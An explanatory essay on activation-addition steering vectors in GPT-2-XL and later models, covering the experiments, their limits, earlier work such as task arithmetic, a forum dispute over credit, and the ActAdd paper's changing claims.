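| "I talk about weddings constantly" − "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 4 | "I went up to my friend and said" | a refusal to help | a plan to talk about weddings |
| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | 10 | "I think you're" | a complaint about advertising costs | obscene insults |
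| "Bush did 9/11 because" − a space | 23 | 1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | Hawaii | "a secret CIA prison" |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" | a square in Paris | the Vatican |

The group disclosed that it selected these texts. For each vector, it generated three pairs of completions and printed the pair it found most compelling. In the post's opening example, "I hate you because" leads to a declaration of love. The group chose this one from thirty because it wanted a striking reversal without profanity. Turner and colleagues use the same example near the start of their paper, but there they mention only choosing the best of three. They also dropped one of twelve vectors because its first three completions were unusually unimpressive.

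The researchers chose the settings for generating text before the experiments began. One setting later seemed odd to them, so they asked an outside researcher to find the best settings for the unmodified model without telling him theirs. All the demonstrations also worked with his settings.

Picking the best of three completions exaggerates the effect somewhat. The choice of contrast pairs is a bigger concern, because the group tried different pairs until it found some that worked. "Anger" minus "Calm" works at a coefficient of 10, but the same words in lower case, with a space before the first, have little effect. The group checked whether the lower-case vector was simply smaller, and it was not. Such a small change should not matter this much if subtraction reliably isolated the idea of anger. Several slight variations on the Eiffel Tower pair also did much worse than the original, and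 nobody understood why.

### Measuring the wedding vector

To get beyond anecdotes, the group measured perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts a text that already exists. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gave to the *k*th token after seeing the earlier ones. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.

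The group divided the perplexity with the vector by the perplexity without it. A ratio below 1 means the vector made the text more likely. A good wedding vector should lower the ratio for sentences about weddings and leave it near 1 for other sentences. If the vector made the model worse at English in general, the ratio for those other sentences would rise above 1.

The group tested the vector "weddings" minus a space, with a coefficient of 1, on two GPT-4 summaries of recent trends, one for the wedding industry and one for the shipping industry. It split the summaries into sentences and scored each separately, because most tokens in a long text are far from the altered positions and their scores would hide any damage. It excluded the predictions made at the directly altered position.

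The program added this vector before each of the model's 48 layers in turn. The wedding sentences became more likely at every layer except the first. Additions before layer 9 made the shipping sentences noticeably less likely, a sign that the model was predicting wedding words where they didn't belong. Between layers 10 and 17, the vector made the wedding sentences more likely without making the shipping sentences less likely. The group got curves of the same shape when it replaced the shipping text with descriptions of Macedonia or a recipe for vegan banana bread.

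Turner and colleagues also measured the vector's effect by counting wedding words in generated text. It worked best at layer 6, where over 90 per cent of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it. But layer 6 falls in the range where the model's predictions of the shipping sentences got worse. At layer 16, the group could raise the coefficient to about 3 before the model's predictions of other text got worse. Some of the group's demonstrations used larger coefficients, which it acknowledged probably degraded the model.

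For one prompt, "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the change was narrow. The probability of "wedding" rose more than tenfold, making it the most likely next word, while "game", "movie" and "conference" became less likely. The group measured the total shift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. "Wedding" contributed 0.781, and the next-largest contribution was 0.024, from the token that begins "bridal".

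A vector made from "worst" minus a space was less precise. The group tried it on 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant. Across nearly all layers, it helped the negative reviews most and the positive ones least, as intended. But from about layer 5 onwards it made all three kinds more likely, so it seems to have partly conveyed that the text was a review.

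### An extra word in the prompt

To test whether adding the vector for "weddings" is just an indirect way of inserting the word into the text, the group compared GPT-2-XL with the vector added at layer 16 to an unmodified GPT-2-XL that had "weddings" in front of each sentence. The group put a space in front of each sentence in the runs with the vector to keep the texts the same length.

| Perplexity ratio | Adding the vector | Prepending "weddings" |
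|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means that the average token became about 14 per cent more likely, and 1.132 means that it became about 12 per cent less likely. Both methods improved predictions on wedding sentences, but only the inserted word made predictions on other sentences much worse. Turner and colleagues call this good evidence that the vector works by some other mechanism, "at least in part".

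The result supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence that activation addition beats prompting. The group readily agreed that a stray "weddings" before a sentence about container ships is a bad prompt. Someone who wanted wedding text would write an instruction. The vector was also added at a layer that had already done well on the same sentences, whereas the prepended word had no setting to tune.

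A second test used the anger vector, which normally consists of activations from just before layer 20. The group replaced these with the model's initial codes for "Anger" and "Calm", from before any layer had processed them, and added those at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual. Activations from just before layer 2 sometimes worked, producing insults in some samples and compliments in others. Magnifying them about 2.9 times, to match the size of the normal vector, helped, but they still worked less well than that vector. So the layers in between had added something that was not in the words alone.

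In other results, the vector seems to act more like an inserted word. The group added a wedding vector at the front, middle and end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Over 100 completions each, the average number of wedding words was 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 respectively, but additions at the end often broke the grammar. With a stronger vector, the most likely tokens after "said" included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". A reader noticed that these make no sense after "said" but follow naturally after "wedding". So at the altered position, the model behaved as though the word there were "wedding".

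The longer wedding vector in the table of demonstrations also led the model to repeat the phrase "talk about weddings", although the program did not add the vector until layer 20. The group had expected information about exact words to matter only in earlier layers and could not explain the repetition.

### Random numbers and huge coefficients

In the maze network, adding random numbers of about the right size had made the mouse move incoherently. GPT-2-XL was much less sensitive to random vectors. When the group added random vectors scaled to the size of "Anger" minus "Calm" at a coefficient of 1, they saw no clear difference in the completions. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger vector's effect therefore came from its direction, and its changes were better targeted.

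This control was incomplete because the anger demonstration used a coefficient of 10. When the group made the random vector ten times larger, the outputs changed noticeably (the model began referring to Shrek as "she") but stayed about as coherent as before.

At a coefficient of 10, the anger vector is nearly ten times as large as the residual stream it is added to. At each position where it is added, the vector then makes up about ten-elevenths of the input to later layers, and the user's prompt supplies the rest. The effect is closer to overwriting the first few words of the prompt than to adding to them.

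The model tolerates this because it rescales each stream to a standard length before a layer processes it. Once the vector dominates a stream, scaling it up further makes little difference. With a coefficient of 2,000, "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable, if odd, text after a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise. But "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" ruined the output at a coefficient of only 100. The group did not know why, though one reader suspected that the two wedding prompts were too similar, since someone who denies talking about weddings constantly probably does talk about them constantly.

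Length may also matter. The anger pair covers two tokens at the start of a three-sentence prompt, leaving the rest intact. The wedding pair cancels at "I", but the words after that don't line up, so the program subtracts "do" from "talk", "not" from "about" and "talk" from "weddings". The pair covers about six positions after the "I", which is most of "I went up to my friend and said". A huge coefficient on the wedding pair would leave the model with very little of the user's prompt to continue.

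Turner also tried adding only the first n of a wedding vector's 1,600 entries in each stream. Completions became more about weddings fairly smoothly as he included more entries. He had given a 75 per cent chance that this would fail, because he expected half a vector to point in a quite different direction. A reader who works on high-dimensional geometry explained that two random directions in a space this large are almost at right angles, while a vector with half its entries set to zero stays much closer to the original. The angle between the truncated vector and the original is typically about 45 degrees (the reader, calculating in his head, said 60), so the truncated vector still resembles "wedding" more than anything else. This does not explain why, for one of the six prompts, 70 per cent of the entries worked better than all of them.

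### What it could not do

The group tried for about an hour but did not find a vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. The vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced an English passage that described an "appelle" first as a mare and then as a donkey. A reader later got French-looking text from the smallest GPT-2 by simultaneously adding 56 vectors built from sentences that switched from English to French partway through.

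Turner found this worked in GPT-2-XL too. It still worked when he reduced the vectors to about 0.8 of their original strength, but not at 0.5. He estimated that vectors this strong made up over 90 per cent of the affected streams, which made him sceptical of the approach. The French was also gibberish, and he thought neither model could write much French anyway. A vector cannot bring out an ability that the weights lack, so this failure is probably partly due to GPT-2 itself.

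In the other failure, which is more informative about the method, the group tried to install a rule using "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH" minus "I can say goose", at layer 10 with a coefficient of 7. Given a sentence about geese in New York's parks, the model produced nonsense with some drawn-out vowels. The group concluded that it could make a model mention some of a vector's content but could not yet give the model conditional instructions. Based on a few brief tests, the group reported that adding two vectors at once, one for love and one for weddings, worked "sometimes".

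### Goals under a plainer name

In the same post, the group said it suspected activation additions could adjust the goals a network pursues as it runs. It also restated the algebraic value-editing conjecture, this time naming "activation additions" as the simple technique. Turner and colleagues kept a version of the claim about goals in their paper, speculating that the method changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities".

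Turner gave three conditions necessary for a vector to make a model strongly helpful. The weights must already contain circuits for helpfulness, some direction in the activations must engage those circuits without disrupting much else, and there must be two inputs that differ mainly along that direction. He thought the second condition was probably true if shard theory was right about the network, and that the third would then probably follow, although finding the inputs would be hard. The method's name no longer referred to shard theory, but the argument that the method could affect a model's goals still relied heavily on it.

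The GPT-2-XL experiments give that argument little support. They show that a vector can change a text's topic, its tone and sometimes what it asserts. GPT-2-XL learned to continue text written by all sorts of people, so a loving sentence after "I hate you because" may only mean that the model is now predicting the text of a different sort of writer. The "praise" vector did not remove the threat from its prompt, and the resulting text was in the voice of someone who wanted to kill a great actor.

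Turner described a better test, which he credited to Tristan Hume. Researchers would instruct a capable model to keep a secret unless it receives a password, check that it does, and then look for a vector that makes it reveal the secret in many different situations. The vector would have to override something the model was otherwise doing reliably, which none of the GPT-2-XL demonstrations tested. Turner gave a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could manage this within eight months.

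## Steering vectors before 2023, and the dispute over earlier work

### A vector for one sentence

The term "steering vector" was a year old when Turner's group adopted it, and it originally had a narrower meaning. Subramani and colleagues wanted to control what a language model writes, which other researchers had done by training special decoders, designing prompts or finetuning. They suspected that a trained model already contains what it needs to produce a given sentence, and that the right intervention would be enough to make it do so.

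Their model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, 12 layers and streams of 768 entries. For each target sentence, the program starts with a vector *z* of random numbers and adds it to the model's activations. It checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the sentence, changes *z* slightly to raise those probabilities, and repeats. If the sentence consists of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the program is looking for

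*ẑ* = argmax_*z* Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *z*),

the vector that makes the sentence most probable, and so gives it the lowest perplexity.

To test a vector, they gave the model only the vector and a start-of-sentence marker, and let it write. They scored the result with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words two texts share and gives 100 for a perfect match. The test sentences came from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia, 64 from each. When they added the vector after layer 6's attention step at every position, the model reproduced every sentence perfectly. When they added it only at the first position, the model still scored 99.8. The score depended heavily on the layer. It was about 34 when they added the vector to the tokens' initial codes, and under 7 when they added it just before the final prediction.

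At two bytes each, the vector's 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, more than the 896 bytes that Subramani and colleagues estimate a 128-token sentence needs as plain text. To test whether the vector could simply be storing the text, they repeated the experiment with shuffled sentences and with random tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random tokens, so the vector relies on what the model has learned about English.

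They also tried a method closer to prompting, optimising extra vectors and placing them before the input like made-up words. One such vector scored 81.7, and even fifty scored only 98.5. This comparison is fairer than the one Turner's group made between its wedding vector and the word "weddings", because both the steering vectors and the made-up words were optimised. But it tests only how well each method reproduces a fixed sentence, which is an unusual use of a language model.

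### From sentences to sentiment

The part of the paper closest to activation addition is about changing the tone of a sentence. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a steering vector for each, and subtracted one average from the other:

*d* = average of the positive vectors − average of the negative vectors.

To make a negative sentence positive, they took the sentence's steering vector *z* and gave the model *z* + *λd*. With *λ* at 0.5 or 1, "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged. At 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". Making a positive sentence negative was harder. "The taste is excellent!" became a loop about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Higher values often made the model's output less fluent, as large coefficients later did in GPT-2-XL.

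The results were about as good as those of a model other researchers had trained for the task. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, although on a different test set. The arithmetic was appealing because it needed so little data, with ten labelled sentences of each kind being enough to stay competitive with some of the specially trained models.

In this vocabulary, a steering vector produces one particular sentence, and the difference *d* that changes its tone is an "offset vector". "Love" minus "Hate" plays the same role as the offset vector, so when Turner's group called its own differences steering vectors, it was using the term for what had earlier been called an offset vector. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* had used the more exact phrase "steering vector difference" when it cited the technique as an example of simple arithmetic that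 changes behaviour without harming capabilities.

That citation also shows that the group knew the term before adopting it. The citation could have been added in the April edits to the post, but the text still calls the technique algebraic value editing. Turner and colleagues borrowed the term openly, citing the 2022 paper in their abstract right after the words "steering vector".

They probably did not get the idea from the same source. Turner said the cheese vector was the first edit he tried, and traced it to others' work on a "truth vector". In the maze post, the team wrote openly about experimenting before reviewing the literature or developing a theory: "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory".

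### Queens, smiles and facts

Subtracting one internal code from another to isolate a concept is older than any of this. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the codes a small network had learned for words obeyed rough equations such as

queen ≈ king + (woman − man).

In the same way, adding the difference between the vectors for Madrid and Spain to the vector for France gave a vector close to the one for Paris. Each word had one fixed vector, whereas activations depend on the whole input.

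In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), Tom White computed a "smile vector" for an image model by averaging the model's codes for smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces without a smile. Adding it made other faces smile, but it also made them less masculine, because the women in his photographs smiled more often than the men. He had to balance the two groups to remove the effect. Any vector computed this way contains everything that separates the two sets of examples, wanted or not. With only one pair of prompts, averaging can't remove an accident of wording, which may be part of the reason small changes to the anger and Eiffel Tower pairs spoiled them.

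By early 2023, a second paper had taken a similar approach with a language model. Hernandez and colleagues changed the factual claims made by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by adding a vector to a single residual stream. They left the weights unchanged, but like Subramani and colleagues, they found the vector by optimisation.

The paper that caused the trouble was *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, from December 2022. If *θ*₀ stands for a model's weights before finetuning and *θ*₁ for the weights afterwards, Ilharco and colleagues compute the task vector *τ* = *θ*₁ − *θ*₀ and build a new model with weights

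*θ*₀ + *λτ*.

A negative *λ* removes a behaviour. To make a model less toxic, one can finetune it on toxic text and then subtract the result.

| Method | What it modifies | How the vector is found | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Activations, at the first position or at all of them | Optimisation, one vector per sentence; then averages and subtraction for sentiment | The target sentence; for sentiment, 100 labelled sentences of each kind |
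| Hernandez and colleagues | Activations, in one residual stream | Optimisation | Examples of the facts or features to edit |
| Task vectors (Ilharco and colleagues) | Weights, permanently | Finetuning, then subtraction | A finetuning dataset for each task |
| ActAdd | Activations, at the first few positions | Subtraction only | One pair of prompts |

The group therefore claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual streams without optimisation, and acknowledged that others had already done so with optimisation. Even this claim needs a small qualification, because Merullo and colleagues, in what the group called parallel work, also used a vector that nobody had optimised. They took the vector that one part of a model adds when it turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", and used it in an unrelated context to turn "China" into "Beijing". The vector came straight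 from the model's own computation, although this is a different sort of steering from making a text more loving.

### The thread under the GPT-2 post

The argument began when a commenter, Dan H, asked whether posts like this one could have more thorough related work sections, since empirical papers usually discuss ten or more such works. He had spent many minutes looking for the task arithmetic paper before finding it mentioned in one sentence of a footnote.

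Oliver Habryka, one of LessWrong's moderators, saw no problem. He counted about ten related works, including those in footnotes, and called the threshold of ten arbitrary. Another reader worked out that a formatting break made the section appear to end after its second work. Dan H agreed that he had misread it, but said that most of the works after the break were much older and that the closest recent paper was still in a footnote. He added that putting such a relevant paper in a footnote would count against the authors in peer review.

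He then quoted Kwa's praise of the post. If Ludwig Schmidt and his co-authors on the task arithmetic paper had come up with a similar idea months earlier without being "x-risk pilled" (motivated by the fear that AI could destroy humanity), he asked, how necessary was that motivation? He also asked how well the forum noticed progress that nobody had posted there.

jsteinhardt took his side and went further. He could not tell whether the post was basically the same as the Schmidt paper, and he assumed that it was. A paragraph that the group had added to explain the difference had not helped. He thought readers should be "pretty worried" that only one person had raised the issue and that a moderator had answered by nitpicking. In his view, other people with the expertise to object had given up on the forum.

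Turner answered that the work was very different. Task arithmetic finetunes a model and edits its weights, and activation addition does neither. He also rejected the charge of nitpicking, since Habryka's reply had helped clear up a real misreading. The related-work appendix cited fourteen papers, and he had written it with jsteinhardt's past complaints about LessWrong posts in mind. He asked what exactly the important point was.

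jsteinhardt's reply was much friendlier. He called the write-up "significantly more thorough than pretty much all content on LessWrong", and said he had commented because it was one of the few machine-learning posts there that seemed likely to teach him something. He had meant his criticism mainly for the moderators, and he thought Dan H had focused too much on the task arithmetic paper. But he thought the post adapted "well-explored ideas" to a purpose the group cared about, and that presenting it as a new way of interacting with language models would mislead readers. Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve the post and the coming paper.

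The group moved works from the post's footnotes to its appendix, removed the confusing break, added subheadings and gave task arithmetic its own paragraph, which dealt with the complaint about layout. The complaint about tone had less effect. The copy on Turner's website still has the heading "Activation additions are a new way of interacting with LLMs", and its conclusion still calls the technique brand new.

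### Was it the same idea?

Turner's answer refutes the accusation that activation addition simply repeated task arithmetic, and by the end jsteinhardt had dropped it for a more interesting claim. He argued that all this work varies one idea, which is to find a direction, by learning or by averaging, and use it to modify either activations or weights. He regarded the choices as roughly interchangeable.

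On averaging, he said that it is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. He gave no derivation, but there is a simple case in which it is exactly right. Suppose a program is learning a direction *w* that separates loving texts from hateful ones by logistic regression, and starts from *w* = 0, so that it gives every text a probability of one half. With *n* texts of each kind and a step size of *η*, the first step of gradient descent moves *w* to

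(*ηn*/2) · (average loving activations − average hateful activations).

Subtraction gives this direction. But the argument covers only programs that learn to tell activations apart. Subramani and colleagues' program instead worked backwards through the later layers from the sentence they wanted. It took many steps, and the first need not point along a difference of averages.

Weight editing and activation editing also overlap in places, as jsteinhardt said. A network's weights usually include biases, and adding a fixed vector to the activations at every position, as Subramani and colleagues sometimes did, has the same effect as adding that vector to one bias. Saving the altered bias would make the edit permanent. But task vectors and activation addition in GPT-2-XL are not equivalent in this way. A task vector changes weights throughout the network, including those that multiply the activations.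 If a layer computes *Wh* and the edit changes *W* by *ΔW*, the layer now computes *Wh* + *ΔW h*, so the size and direction of the change depend on the input. Activation addition in GPT-2-XL adds its vector at only the first few positions, which a change to a bias can't reproduce because a bias applies at every position.

It is odd that the critics spent so much time on task arithmetic, because there was a much closer precedent. In its appendix, the group called the paper by Subramani and colleagues its most related work and admitted that their results were "highly similar" in many ways. In the present text, that paper is one of the two works that come before the point where the break used to be, so Dan H had probably seen it. Yet neither critic built a case on it, although it was the best paper to use if they wanted to show that the idea was not new. In his long comment, jsteinhardt said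 that he would be surprised if nobody working on controllable text generation had tried modifying activations, though he did not know for sure. Subramani and colleagues had done so a year earlier, using averages and subtraction.

### What the forum had noticed

The charge of insularity is harder to judge, partly because it did not distinguish the authors from their readers. It fits the authors poorly, because they already knew the task arithmetic paper. Their March maze post described task arithmetic in the main text as a "dual" of their own technique and said that both seemed useful for alignment. In May they made the bad layout decision to move this description to a footnote, which Turner explained as a way of getting readers to the results sooner.

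Kwa's enthusiasm is better evidence for the critics. After a commenter pressed him on task arithmetic, he said he had thought about the paper briefly and was "very impressed by it as well", and he thanked the commenter for pointing him to places that track safety papers outside the forum. This suggests that he had not given the paper much weight when he ranked the post above everything else. But he had already named steering through weights as an alternative, and said he preferred activations because he feared that in future systems the results of a model's thinking might be far removed from its weights. By 25 May he had changed his ranking, and considered training on human feedback more impressive for what it can make systems do.

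Other readers cited outside research, which does not fit the picture of a forum that ignores it. One pointed to a 2022 paper in which graduate students read through the words associated with internal vectors and found that many of the vectors carried a recognisable concept. Another mentioned his own laboratory's work on editing concepts in image generators. These comments also show that the appendix was incomplete, as Dan H had complained. jsteinhardt offered no evidence beyond the thread itself for the claim that experts had given up on LessWrong. Such evidence would be hard to find because people who have left do not comment.

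The dispute also reflected a disagreement about what standards a forum post should meet. One participant suggested treating publication on LessWrong like submission to a journal, with the comments as the referees' reports. By that standard the thread was a success, because the post was better by the end. Another said that a forum should not have to meet a journal's standards. Habryka observed that papers Dan H had co-written also dealt with related work in half a sentence each. Dan H replied that the depth of a comparison should depend on how close the works are, and that comparisons with the two nearest methods took up about half the text of one of his papers.

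In a later thread about a post on how language models refuse requests, Dan H said that researchers may post updates without a full literature review if they accept that they should not expect others to cite them. He had a personal interest by then, since he was arguing that a paper he had worked on already contained much of what the post reported. Still, his condition is reasonable, and Turner's group was not offering to accept it. The group wanted credit for a new family of techniques, and such a claim invites questions about earlier techniques of the same kind.

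### The comparison nobody had run

One reader defended activation addition by saying that it needs orders of magnitude less data and computing than task arithmetic, because it requires no training. Dan H accepted this and asked the critics' best question, which was whether activation addition performed worse as a result. The reader agreed that a referee could sensibly demand a direct test, for example on reducing toxic text, but nobody in the thread had results from one.

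Turner did not claim to know whether activation additions would prove more useful than task vectors. He expected them to have extreme advantages if they could control a model's priorities, but if they changed only style, he thought task vectors would probably matter more. He conceded that finetuning edits can also be combined, so his method was not unique in offering the hope of mixing many separate adjustments. He also described an advantage of task vectors that he had not mentioned in the post, which is that someone who can't train a model to be more honest might be able to train it to be less honest and subtract the difference.

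Direct comparisons remained scarce for some time. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported that there was still no benchmark for comparing steering methods, and introduced one. On Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, prompting steered best and finetuning came second, ahead of methods that work on a model's internal representations. The abstract lists supervised steering vectors among those methods but not task vectors, so the result does not answer the question about task arithmetic. It does support the suspicion behind that question, that a method which skips training may steer less well.

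## The ActAdd paper, its versions and its reviewing

Readers of the forum post had asked for a comparison with task vectors, and a full paper was the obvious place for it. In the September 2023 summary, *ActAdd*, the group promised only to write up the GPT-2 work with "a few systematic tests" added. Over the next year they added more tests and made larger claims, then withdrew the largest one.

### From post to preprint

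Turner had written much of the forum post. Gavin Leech, of the University of Bristol, used it to write the paper's main text. He also formalised the algorithm, designed new experiments and reviewed the literature. On his website, he says he spent 190 hours on the work.

The same website has a 2023 abstract of the paper. In it, Turner and colleagues claim that the method controls a model's output "without damaging the model's performance" and takes far less computing and effort than finetuning or training on human feedback. They end by calling ActAdd "the first? alignment method" that needs no training data or gradient descent (the question mark is theirs). In *ActAdd*, they call the method only "unusual" in this respect, and they make an exception for the contrast pair, which is a small amount of data.

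The first four arXiv versions, from August 2023 to June 2024, are titled *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. "Without Optimization" distinguishes the method from that of Subramani and colleagues, who had found each vector by gradient descent. Some optimisation remains in a looser sense, because a user still has to choose two prompts, a layer and a coefficient. The authors later reported choosing the layer and coefficient by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. They usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24.

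The paper has a longer discussion of earlier work, which the forum critics had wanted. It includes a precedent from 2020, the Plug-and-Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues, which uses a separate classifier for each desired attribute to adjust a model's activations as it generates text. This confirms jsteinhardt's expectation that someone in controllable text generation had already tried modifying activations.

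Turner and colleagues also describe inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues developed independently in 2023 to make models more truthful. Li's group trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to find the parts of a model that respond differently to true and false statements, then added vectors there at every position in the text. Inference-time intervention needs dozens of examples, whereas ActAdd needs only two prompts. Both methods compute their vectors from differences between prompts, so Turner and colleagues put them in the same row of their table of steering methods. Task vectors, which are computed from differences after finetuning, are in a separate row. The table keeps the distinction Turner had drawn in the thread, but it doesn't show which method works better.

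### Weddings in 300,000 documents

In the forum post, the group had tested the wedding vector on two short summaries written by GPT-4. For the paper, it used OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages. The group counted a document as wedding-related if it contained any of nine words, such as "bride", "married" and "honeymoon", and sampled 300,000 documents, half of them wedding-related. It then split the documents into sentences and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on them with and without the same vector, added at layer 16.

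The more relevant weddings were to a text, the more the vector improved the model's predictions, and the model predicted unrelated text about as well as before. The labels are crude, since a news report that mentions a married man counts as wedding-related, but this should shrink the measured difference between the two groups of documents. This is much better evidence than a few dozen sentences from GPT-4, and it agrees with the earlier result.

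A vector could also lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to its topic. To check this, the group averaged the change in log-probability for each token that occurred more than 20 times in 500 of the documents, which contained about half a million tokens. The largest increases were mainly for wedding-related tokens, while the largest decreases were smaller and had no obvious theme.

In a sweep across layers, the vector's success rate in generated text peaked at over 90 per cent at layer 6. The effect was present from the first layer and declined after the sixth. Turner and colleagues write that the middle layers work best, as they expected from earlier work. Layer 6 of 48 is far from the middle, so their remark fits the perplexity tests better than this sweep.

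Other topics were harder to steer towards, or at least looked harder by the group's measure. The group tried single-word vectors for a range of topics at a coefficient of 2, generated 100 completions for each, and asked GPT-3.5 whether they were about the topic. Relevance rose by 5 to 20 per cent for every topic except "art". These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90 per cent for weddings, which came from counting wedding words. Still, a typical vector is less effective than the wedding result suggests. When the group later repeated the test with 1,000 completions per topic and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, relevance rose by 5 to 25 per cent for every topic.

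To look for side effects, the group used 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, part of a benchmark of general knowledge. The model has to complete each sentence with a fact, and the score is how often the right answer is among its *K* most probable tokens. Adding a vector on an unrelated subject made almost no difference for any value of *K* tested. This suggests that the vector does little harm to factual recall, but the test is narrow. Some of the sentences give GPT-2 very little context, and a one-word answer can't show whether the model would still write a coherent paragraph.

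The group also measured how much ActAdd slows a model down, and found that the percentage increase in run time shrank as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion weights. This is unsurprising, because adding a few vectors at one layer takes little work compared with running all the layers of a large model.

### Toxic text and film reviews

In 2024 the group compared ActAdd with other ways of controlling what a model writes, using two open models from Meta, OPT (6.7 billion weights) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion).

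The first comparison used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to produce abusive text. The group drew five random samples of 1,000 openings, had the models continue them, and scored the results with the Perspective API, a public service that rates how toxic a text is. ActAdd lowered OPT's average score from 0.134 to 0.112 and LLaMA-3's from 0.114 to 0.108. The closest competing method on OPT was PREADD, with 0.122. PREADD also uses a contrast between prompts, but it compares the model's next-token predictions rather than its activations.

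On this basis, Turner and colleagues claimed the state of the art in detoxification. However, they had taken the other methods' numbers from earlier papers, and two of those methods had been run on versions of GPT-2. They also left out a method with a reported toxicity of 0.043, well under half of ActAdd's. They could not reproduce its result, which is a good reason to exclude it. They also considered its disfluency of 54.6 too high for practical use, but they kept PREADD in the comparison with a disfluency of 56.6. Disfluency here is the perplexity that a separate language model gives the text, so strange text scores high.

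The oddest entry is for prompting. OPT's toxicity rose from 0.134 to 0.200 when it was given a prompt instead of a steering vector, so the prompt is a weak baseline.

In the second comparison, the models had to continue IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The scores are the proportions of continuations that a classifier judged successful.

| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
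|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.138 | 0.417 |
| LLaMA-3, ActAdd | 0.268 | 0.669 |
| OPT, unsteered | 0.175 | 0.445 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.432 | 0.564 |
| OPT, PREADD | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 0.551 |
| Prompting | 0.307 | 0.365 |

The authors claimed state-of-the-art performance in turning negative reviews positive because ActAdd had a success rate of 0.669 on LLaMA-3. PREADD's rate of 0.624 was on OPT, where ActAdd scored only 0.564. ActAdd did raise LLaMA-3's success rate by 0.252, more than the 0.179 by which PREADD raised OPT's. But the authors had no figure for PREADD on LLaMA-3, so they could not tell how much of the lead came from the method and how much from the model.

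Both PREADD and FUDGE outperformed ActAdd, although Turner and colleagues wrote that only one method did, and that it was much less fluent. That description fits PREADD, whose disfluency was 68.4 against ActAdd's 24.2. FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to guide the choice of words, had a disfluency of 25.1, though its continuations were somewhat less relevant to the reviews and it may have been running on a different model.

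LLaMA-3 was hard to steer toward negative reviews, and the authors suspected that Meta's efforts to make its output well behaved had made this harder. When they steered its reviews to be positive, the similarity between review and continuation dropped from 0.426 to 0.275. Some drop is natural when the tone reverses, but the model may also have been changing the subject.

### A new title and an "elicitation overhang"

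On 10 October 2024 the paper became *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The new title dropped "Activation Addition" and "Without Optimization", and named the family of methods instead of the specific operation. The abstract still mentions that the method needs no "machine optimization", and the method is still called ActAdd. ActAdd is the only member of the family that the authors propose and test, so the new title is broader than the experiments. They justify it by listing among their contributions that they "unify past literature" to introduce activation engineering.

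The paper also opened with a new argument. A model does much better on many benchmarks when a user asks it to think step by step or shows it correct answers to unrelated questions. Neither technique gives the model information about the problem or changes its weights, so it must already have had the ability. Turner and colleagues therefore proposed that there is an "elicitation overhang", meaning that people do not know how to draw out all the knowledge and abilities of advanced models. They hoped activation engineering would reduce this overhang more reliably than prompting.

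To explain why prompts might not be enough, they imagine a model trained on the writings of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But if it has learned its training data accurately, it will assign a very low probability to eloquent mathematics, because the data contains none. There may then be no prompt that produces eloquent mathematics, but adding to the activations might switch on both sets of machinery at once.

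The step-by-step example shows that a model can have abilities that a plain question doesn't reveal. But a prompt revealed them, so the example is no evidence of abilities that prompts can't reach. The example of the poets and mathematicians is meant to provide that evidence, but doesn't quite do so. Asked for something unlike anything in its training data, such as a proof in verse, a model might well combine the two styles, depending on how it generalises. The argument also requires the two additions to work together without interfering. When the group had tried this with love and weddings in GPT-2-XL, it worked only "sometimes".

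None of the benchmarks tests for an overhang, either. They cover topic, tone and abuse, which prompts can also influence. Such a test would need a task that a model fails with the best available prompts but passes with a vector. The authors considered GPT-2 too weak to show any effect on reasoning, and later acknowledged that they had not examined reasoning.

They also had practical arguments for vectors over prompts. A user can increase a vector's coefficient gradually, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. A vector also takes up no room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. But the user has to search for good settings, and companies that sell access to their models generally don't expose the activations.

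### The claim withdrawn

Leech's website also has a later text of the paper, which he calls the ICLR 2025 version. It has the October title but a much more cautious abstract.

| Text | Effect on other abilities | Standing among rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 abstract | "without damaging the model's performance" | No claim |
| October 2024 | "preserving performance on off-target tasks" | State of the art in detoxification and in turning negative sentiment positive |
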